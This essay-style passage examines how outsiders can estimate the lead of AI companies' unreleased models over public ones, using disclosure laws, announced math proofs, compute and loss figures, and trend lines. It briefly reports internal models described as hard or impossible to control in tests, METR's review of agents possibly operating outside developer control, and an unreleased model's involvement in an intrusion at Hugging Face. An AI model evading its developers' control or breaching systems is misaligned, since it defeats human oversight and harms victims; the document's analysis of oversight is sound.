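OpenAI has disclosed several unreleased models individually, including o3. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Outsiders learned that the model existed and roughly why it was worrying, but that is hard to convert into a gap in points or months. OpenAI intended to release both o3 and Astra and has since done so. Neither announcement is comparable to Anthropic's scores for Model 2, which Anthropic meant to keep for itself. OpenAI's closest equivalent is the set of loss figures that Cotra and Denain analysed, which includes an internal model.

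Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Agreeing to review these models does not by itself commit the company to telling the public about them. An outsider could know that a review must have taken place without knowing how capable the model was.

Some companies have let outsiders look at their internal use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might start operating outside their developers' control. It found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The study covered the four weeks to 16 March and METR published it on 19 May, so its most recent information was already two months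 old.

### What the law requires

Anthropic's risk reports are separate from its legal filings. In its February report, the company said it would address differing legal requirements, including California's, in other documents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of the risk from internal use.

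New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. The EU's code of practice is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models before putting it on the market.

| Rules | What companies report about internal use | Who receives it | How often | What the public sees |
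|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The company's framework, but not the summaries |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Risk summaries similar to California's, and safety incidents | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | The company's framework and the office's yearly reports |
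| EU code of practice | How a model has been used, including to develop other models | EU AI Office | Before the model goes on the market, then at least every six months for the most capable | A summary, where needed to manage the risk |

None of these rules requires a company to tell the public that it has a model like Model 2. SB 53 requires a public report on a new frontier model only when the company makes the model available to others. The EU code also takes effect mainly when a model goes on the market. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, which could be long before release. But this duty applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether it covers a model built purely for internal research.

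The disclosures that state governments receive are also of limited use for measuring the capability gap. A company can summarise the risk from using a model internally without giving a benchmark score or the date staff began using it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Faster AI research isn't on the list, although it is the effect of Model 2 that METR and Anthropic tried hardest to measure. California officials may therefore know more than the public about the dangers of internal models without knowing any more about how far ahead of released models they are.

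### Can regulators ask about models they have never heard of?

Critics of disclosure laws sometimes argue that regulators can demand only what they already know exists. If nobody outside Anthropic had heard of Model 2, no official could have asked for its test scores.

A law can cover models that regulators don't know exist. SB 53 covers a company's internal use of any frontier model, so the duty applies to a secret model as soon as the company assesses the risk from using it. A regulator could go further and ask each company for the date and score of every model that most of its employees can use, without knowing beforehand how many there are.

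The argument applies much more strongly to checking companies' answers. A tax office can require people to declare income it knows nothing about, but it catches false returns by comparing them with records from employers and banks. AI regulators have few such records. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most information about the technology and its risks has come from the companies themselves, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police their own safety. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and protects employees who report serious dangers. Those employees may be the regulator's best chance of learning that a company's summary has left something out.

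The wording also leaves a loophole, because a company only has to send California summaries of the assessments it makes. If an assessment is narrow, its summary will be too, and an official who doesn't know what the model can do has little basis for objecting.

In the August report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The public learned of this about four months after the lapse ended. An outsider would hardly have thought to ask about it, and a regulator asking only about named models would have missed it. A general duty to report failed safeguards could have brought it out earlier.

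Voluntary disclosure makes it easier to demand more information later. Because Anthropic and METR acknowledged that a private version of the August report existed, outsiders know which document to ask for. Mowshowitz has since urged Congress to obtain METR's full findings, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A company that published nothing would be harder to question in detail, so companies have an incentive to stay silent unless the law requires the same openness of all of them.

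### The measurements Anthropic proposed

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed figures that AI companies could publish about their internal work. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, covered the proposal on 17 September, five days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures and gives a first set of results for the company itself:

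- how much of its AI research and development AI does;
- how well the company can oversee, and intervene in, what AI agents do on its systems;
- how it divides its computing power between different uses.

The first measure is the most relevant to the capability gap. If AI does a rising share of the research, the company may be producing better models faster, and the same release delay would then create a larger gap. But the speed-up can be much smaller than AI's share of the work suggests. Suppose that AI takes over 90% of the steps in a project, but the other 10% used to take half of the total time and still takes as long as before. Even if AI did its steps instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

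Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to check the figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. This would go well beyond an ordinary pre-release evaluation. For Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. Evaluators with this little access have to take most of the scores on trust, while those working inside the company could check how staff had produced them and might notice a model that nobody had mentioned.

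Giving evaluators more access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's eleven-week assessment, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable for training methods, but it applies less to the date a model became available to most employees and its score on a public index, the two facts that would help outsiders most. Neither is among the three proposed measures. Brinsa considers the date one of the most useful pieces of information in METR's assessment because it places unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. If companies published this date for every model, even several months late, outsiders could calculate past release delays directly.

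## What do results, incidents and insiders reveal?

A company may announce a theorem that its best internal model proved, even if it publishes no score or date for that model. Since 2025, mathematical proofs have been some of the best evidence outsiders get from announced results, because outsiders can check a proof without seeing the model. Security incidents and employees have revealed more, though less precisely.

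### Mathematical results

| Date | Result | Unreleased model | First comparable result from a public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI, general-purpose reasoning model | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 |
| 20 May 2026 | Disproof of a 1946 conjecture about distances between points | OpenAI, unnamed | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
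| 1 August 2026 | Ten results on long-standing open problems | OpenAI, internal version of Astra | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| 8 September 2026 | Proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down | OpenAI, in training since 28 August | None yet |
| 6 October 2026 | Hundreds of results at once | OpenAI, unnamed | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026, for a single result |
| 20 November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic, "research" version of Claude | None yet |
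| 4 December 2026 | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | OpenAI, unnamed | None yet |

The last column is a matter of judgment, since no two open problems are equally hard.

The Olympiad is a contest for school students. OpenAI reported that its model scored 35 of 42 points. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that reached gold-medal level on the same problems. The medal was weak evidence of research ability. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not yet on the horizon, but one came 16 months later.

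The first research result in the table concerns Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved the central conjecture about it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another decades-old problem. That was two months after OpenAI's announcement, but Fable 5 had been on sale since 9 June, so the public may have had the ability after only three weeks and taken until July to use it.

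The wait after the August results was also short. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public about five weeks later. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000, at the prices of a model it already sold.

By then OpenAI had a better model, and in the same week it published that model's proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can start out smooth and still reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calls the model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and describes the effort in unusual detail. On 1 September the company set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem.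 The agents could run code, read stored web pages and message each other. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a model writes. Astra then took another 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

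Outsiders learned of this model only eleven days after its training began and a week after the first agents started work.

Much less is known about how OpenAI produced the October results. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes them to an unreleased model. The closest result from a public model came on 23 November, when three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the three credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone could buy. One such result doesn't show that a public model could produce hundreds of them.

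The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is about where the zeros of a certain function lie, and so how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In August a research version of Claude tried to prove it and failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the model had raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Alpöge announced the proof of the hypothesis 102 days after Anthropic's post, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it the next day, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

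Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He also said Claude surpassed him in the final stages. The proof is therefore evidence of what this Claude model could do with a first-rate specialist, which may be more than it could do alone.

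A model described as a "research version" may have little or no lead over the models the public can use. Anthropic used an internal research model to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and six billion output tokens. The company rated that model as roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, which it sells.

OpenAI's December disproof concerns shapes that can be stretched continuously, but not smoothly, into the four-dimensional sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), six papers from an unnamed internal model construct such shapes, and Lean accepted a proof that at least one exists. Like the reports on the Riemann proof, GeekRadar's article doesn't state how much computing the model used. The model had human work to build on. Morrison writes in *The smooth 4d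 Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that one of the model's two proofs follows a programme that Morrison helped develop as a research mathematician.

### Why a result sets only a minimum

A correct proof shows that the model could solve that problem at least once, with the effort and help it had. The best internal model must be at least that capable in mathematics, but it could be much stronger, and its usual performance could be much worse than the proof suggests.

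Companies choose which results to publish. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls its August results a "selection", and Willison noted that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If a model has a chance p of solving each of n equally hard problems, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company's AI has a 1% chance of solving each of 300 problems, the company has a 95% chance of at least one success to announce. Leaving out the failures also understates the cost of a success. If each attempt costs $2,000 and 1% succeed, each success costs $200,000 on average.

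With a steepness of 0.1, the formula behind the ability indices places a model that solves 1% of a set of equally hard problems 46 points below one that solves half of them. An outsider who sees only the successes can't tell these two models apart, and 46 points is several times larger than any capability gap a company has disclosed.

The Navier–Stokes announcement is a partial exception, because OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attempted all six Millennium problems that were still open and solved one. However, OpenAI cut the other five attempts short to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, so those failures don't show how the model would have done with the same effort on each problem.

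An impressive result may also reflect heavy spending rather than a more capable model. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $1.3 million. A customer with $2,000 could buy 200 million tokens at that price, 1/650 of what the work used. Customers who fail to match the result may therefore lack the model or just the money. To find out which, someone would have to give a public model the same number of agents and the same budget.

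Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A company's internal models could therefore be a year ahead of its released products at proofs but no better at office work.

Results give some idea of how long the public lag is. Comparable public results followed the first three in the table after four months, two months and five weeks, which is similar to the release delays of ordinary models. But the three hardest results have no public match yet, so an average that leaves them out would be too low, just as the average release delay is too low when it leaves out unreleased models.

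Results can also help compare companies. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently by adding and multiplying. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson thinks the techniques look similar, though Anthropic's result is somewhat stronger. Navier–Stokes took OpenAI more than three days, so it is very unlikely to have started this proof from nothing that morning, and the two companies were probably close in this field. OpenAI may even have had its proof ready for weeks and published only because Anthropic did. The date of an announcement is therefore only the latest date by which a company could have gained an ability, and competition can affect how long the company waits to announce it.

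### The Hugging Face intrusion

An unreleased model was also involved in the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Outsiders learned from the disclosure that at least one internal model could cause a serious security breach at a real company. Such a breach is stronger evidence of hacking ability than a score on a practice target.

It is harder to tell how far ahead of public models this one was, because a breach depends on the target's defences as well as the attacker's skill, and a public model might have done the same with its safeguards removed. But accidents are still useful evidence because the developer doesn't select them to impress people. The victim also has its own records, so the developer can't fully control what outsiders learn.

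### What employees told Axios

On 24 November Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and said the newest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some people wanted to keep future ones for internal use.

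Mills gives no test score or other measurement for "far more powerful". Ten days later, Kaplan's charts provided one for Anthropic, the 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2, which is about three months of progress at the recent pace. Someone who uses both models every day might well call the leading one far more powerful, so the testimony is compatible with the charts, but it would also have been compatible with a lead of a year.

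The two dozen sources are also not fully independent, because colleagues use the same models and hear the same arguments. The most alarmed are probably the most willing to talk to a journalist. But with so many sources, the report is unlikely to rest on one resentful employee or a misunderstanding.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson said how far ahead the models were. A denial would have been evidence against the report, but the lack of one is only weak evidence for it, since companies often avoid discussing unreleased products.

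### Is working inside a company worth 2.5 months?

In a May 2026 post written with Anders, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated the advantage of being an insider. He compared learning more by joining a leading AI company with having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months from now, and asked which n would make the two equally useful for helping AI to go well. His guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median view of the company employees he has asked.

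This is close to the three months from Kaplan's charts, but the agreement doesn't confirm either figure, because Shlegeris wasn't estimating a capability gap. He cares most about how companies train their models to behave safely and how trustworthy the people in charge are, then about unreleased capabilities, and then about technical secrets. If every company released its models on the day it finished them, the capability gap would be zero, but an employee would still know many things Shlegeris doesn't.

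His number can also be smaller than the gap, because the crystal ball covers every company while an employee sees inside only one. Suppose three companies each have internal models five months ahead of the public, and news about each is equally valuable. Joining one gives him five months of foresight about a third of the field, which is worth about as much as 1.7 months of foresight about all of it.

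The comparison also depends on who makes it. Shlegeris often talks to AI company employees and hears rumours, and his crystal ball would show him future rumours as well as future publications. Someone who only reads the news has more to gain from a job at an AI company. Shlegeris also leaves out the benefit of using the newest models for research, which is a large part of what a capability gap means in practice.

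He thought employees knew only slightly more than outsiders about what models could do, because releases came quickly. That was reasonable in May, but it fits the autumn less well, because OpenAI had a clearly stronger model the week it launched Astra.

### The record of rumours

In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery they feared could threaten humanity. The report connected the warning with Q*, a project whose model could solve maths problems at the level of grade-school students. The rumour was right that OpenAI had found something important, which led to o1, but it was a poor guide to the size of the advance. The warning suggested an enormous lead over public models, while the reported skill suggested none, because GPT-4 was already public and could solve most grade-school problems. The model OpenAI eventually released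 was much better than earlier models in some areas.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. The rumour was exaggerated, but it was one of the reasons they started work on Navier–Stokes. After finishing, they contacted Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, believing that the two had solved the same problem. The pair had in fact solved a related one, the forced Euler problem, which isn't on the Clay Institute's list. Even a rival company, with better contacts than almost any outsider, had overestimated what others had achieved. By late November, AI had helped to solve two Millennium problems after all. Because a false rumour can seem accurate twelve weeks later, anyone tracking rumours should record the date and the exact claim.

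Official statements can fail in the same way. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers Bloom didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026, with proofs in Lean, Bloom called them "big news".

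These cases, and the press reports that described GPT-5.5 under its code name a month before its release, suggest that rumours are better evidence of whether something exists than of how good it is. The sample is tiny, and people remember striking rumours more easily than dull ones. The sample also excludes secrets that never leaked. Buck and Anders report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which help to predict AI progress, before DeepMind published them. A month without rumours is therefore weak evidence that the companies have nothing new.

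Insiders can misjudge capabilities too. The success of ChatGPT surprised people who had worked on it, and DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most employees of American AI companies seem to have expected. Employees who have used a model are good sources on what it did, but they are less reliable on how it compares with models elsewhere.

### Motives to boast, warn and conceal

Companies gain customers, recruits and investment by appearing to be ahead. OpenAI said it announced the Navier–Stokes proof because it was important to inform the world about the pace of progress and upcoming models. Both motives may be real, and both encourage companies to publish their most impressive results. Employees who want a slowdown also have a reason to stress how powerful the models are, and several told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. Executives and worried employees therefore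 both tend to overstate what the models can do, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. OpenAI said little about the methods behind o1 while it was ahead, and a company with a valuable technique may publish nothing that would help rivals copy it. Shlegeris adds that even in informal conversation, the safety researchers he knows usually tell him only what their employers would approve of.

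Motives matter least when outsiders can check the claim. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of why a company published it. When outsiders can't test a claim, such as that a model is "far more powerful", it helps to ask whether the speaker had a reason to say the opposite. Anthropic could have boasted about the model behind the Fermat proof but described it as only about as good as Fable 5.1, which makes the description more believable. OpenAI's statement that it had a much better model than Astra is a mixed case. The company may have impressed investors, but it also told customers that the product they had just received was already out of date.

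## What can be inferred from computing power and public trends?

Large data centres are harder to hide than information that emerges only through announcements or leaks, because they need land, permits and a power supply. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing power a company has and, from that, how strong a model it could train. They can also estimate a model's strength without hardware data, by extending the trend in public models' scores.

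### From electricity to one training run

An estimate that starts from electricity takes four steps to reach the size of a training run:

chips = power supply / power per chip

total operations = chips × useful operations per second × seconds

development operations = total operations × share not spent on serving customers

largest run = development operations × share that goes into one model

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Power per chip includes cooling and networking. The useful speed is well below the advertised one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The table shows the steps for an invented company. Its run lasts about three to four months, which is what outsiders usually assume for the largest runs, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026).

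| Input | Best guess | Range | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 500 MW | 400 to 625 MW | |
| Power per chip | 2 kW | 1.6 to 2.5 kW | 250,000 chips |
| Useful operations per chip per second | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁰ a second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 83 to 120 days | 1.7 × 10²⁷ in total |
| Share for development | 50% | 33 to 75% | 8.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of that in the largest run | 20% | 8 to 50% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

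If every guess were wrong in the same direction, the largest run could be anywhere from 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations. Independent errors partly cancel. When each input could be off by a factor k, the combined factor is

combined factor = e^√(sum of (ln k)²)

For this company, the uncertainty is a factor of 3 in either direction, which gives a range from 5.7 × 10²⁵ to 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That range includes 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53, so we can't tell from this estimate whether the run passed it.

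Most of the uncertainty comes from the last row. Knowing the power supply exactly would lower the outsider's combined factor only from 3.02 to 2.95, while knowing the share that went into the largest run would lower it to 1.85. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish figures on how they divide their computing power, and these would therefore help much more than better satellite pictures of data centres.

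### From a training run to ability

The final step needs a formula that links operations to a score, such as

ability = α + β × log₁₀(operations × efficiency)

Here α and β are constants fitted to earlier models, and efficiency is how much a company gets out of each operation with its methods and data. Suppose a tenfold increase in operations adds 10 points. Misjudging the number of operations by a factor of 3 then shifts the estimate by 4.8 points. If efficiency is also uncertain by a factor of 4, the total error is 7.7 points in either direction, which is more than the 6.9-point lead in Anthropic's December figures.

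Efficiency varies at least that much in practice. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its index scores, but it labels the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
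| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

By these estimates, xAI used more than seven times as many operations for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 was slightly weaker. Six months after Grok 4, the Chinese company Moonshot matched it with about a ninetieth as many operations.

The capability gap is easier to estimate than ability itself, because it depends only on a ratio:

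capability gap = β × log₁₀(internal operations × internal efficiency / (public operations × public efficiency))

An outsider who overestimates the operations in both training runs by a factor of four still gets the right gap. But companies usually keep their newest methods secret, so outsiders can miss gains in efficiency. If a company's internal model used twice as many operations as its public one and was also twice as efficient, the gap would be 6 points, but an outsider who could count only the operations would estimate 3.

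### Testing the estimates against Anthropic's disclosure

In spring 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power, that the company had trained Mythos with around 10²⁷ operations. On 4 December Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

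Greenblatt could still be right, because "most" allows exceptions and the largest models are the most likely exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of AI models, made this point in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure. But if Mythos did use less than 10²⁶ operations, Greenblatt's guess was more than ten times too high.

Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models is a better test. He first guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the work of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He now thinks that some Opus models, probably 4.5 to 4.8, were below 10²⁶, which would make his first guess at least three times too high. He now guesses that Anthropic used the equivalent of 25,000 H100s and calculated with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. An H100 performs half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the two changes reduce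 the total to 7.5 × 10²⁵. Given the invented company's ranges, an error of about this size is to be expected.

The errors may be smaller for other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their data and the belief favors his own company. He also acknowledged that publishing the information would reduce Anthropic's competitive advantage.

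Since the released models' scores are already known, the corrected number of operations means that Anthropic got more ability out of each operation than outsiders thought. A small supply of chips is therefore weaker evidence of a small capability gap than it seemed before December. Laws that use a threshold number of operations have the same problem. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

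### What pretraining loss adds

Pretraining loss is a more direct measure than operations because it reflects a company's efficiency as well as its spending. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that companies should adopt loss as a shared measure. Kaplan's post was a reply to Pachocki's.

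Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. One takes the natural logarithm of each such probability, averages over all n tokens and changes the sign:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. It measured their loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives each correct token. For example, a model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 25% would have a loss of 0.73. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.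 These losses mean that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

Cotra and Denain, writing with Tom Cunningham, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer pace, the internal model's lead of 0.029 equals 2.2 months of progress, compared with 16 months at the older pace.

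The newer pace is the better choice for a lead that arose in late 2026, but it may not last. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before GPT-5.5. The sudden fall could reflect two years of accumulated research being applied at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little held-out data.

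Kaplan's figures allow a closer comparison, because they pair each loss with a score on the AECI.

| Claude model | Month on Kaplan's charts (2026) | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
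| Unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The unreleased August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Loss leaves out post-training, which can change scores a lot, so an outsider who sees only losses can miss large gains. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, yet they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points less. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI gained almost 28 points on Epoch AI's index in the nearly three years between those two models, so most of the gain must have come from post-training.

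Losses from different companies are not comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a 25% chance. If one model treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39 per token. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its loss is 0.69 per token, although the models predict equally well. So Anthropic's loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's loss of 0.732 don't show which company is ahead.

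Loss is most useful as an early sign that a company has a stronger base for its next models, but it doesn't show what those models will be able to do. Pachocki expects transformative abilities to appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.7, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Published losses could also become less reliable if companies agree to limits based on them. Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss.

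### Extending the public trend

Extrapolation needs only public scores and a guess at the release delay. If staff start using a model today and the public gets it H months from now, the model should be close to the public trend on the day it comes out. An outsider can therefore estimate its ability today by reading the trend H months ahead:

internal ability today = public trend today + b × H

Here b is the number of points the trend gains per month. The expected gap is b × H, the same as g × H/T in the earlier formula.

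A straight line fitted to seven record-setting models in Epoch AI's table, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, rises by 1.1 points a month. At that rate, a release delay of one to four months would mean a gap of 1.1 to 4.4 points.

Anthropic's figures provide a test. Its best public model gained 9.5 points between 9 June and 9 November, or 1.9 a month. METR's observations put the delay for the November release at a minimum of 47 days, which implies a gap of at least 2.9 points. The actual lead over Fable 5.2 was 6.9 points, or about three and a half months at this pace. (The older rate of 28.8 points a year gives just under three months, but it comes from an earlier version of the index. Anthropic's scores for the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rose from 161.3 in June to 169.9 in December, so it is safer not to mix versions.)

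The lead is not always that large. In a graph from METR's assessment of Anthropic, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) found two unreleased models that shared dates with public ones. The unreleased models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, or about three weeks. A trend line gives an average, so it estimates the gap poorly just after a company's capabilities jump.

Estimates also depend on whether the trend comes from the whole industry or a single company. According to nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. In early 2026, applying the industry trend to Anthropic would have meant using a slope that came mostly from another company's models. Fitting a separate trend for each company avoids this, but each trend has fewer data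 points and so a larger error.

Forecasts from time horizons have recently been too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of the METR software tasks that the best model would be able to complete by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Her median was 24 hours, and she put a 20% chance on more than about 40. By March, she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). In its November update, METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks about a work week long, close to the top of her range.

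In the title of that update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Measurement was already difficult with Opus 4.6, whose 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace, so an outsider can't use the test to measure a three-month lead. Cotra explains that the interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them.

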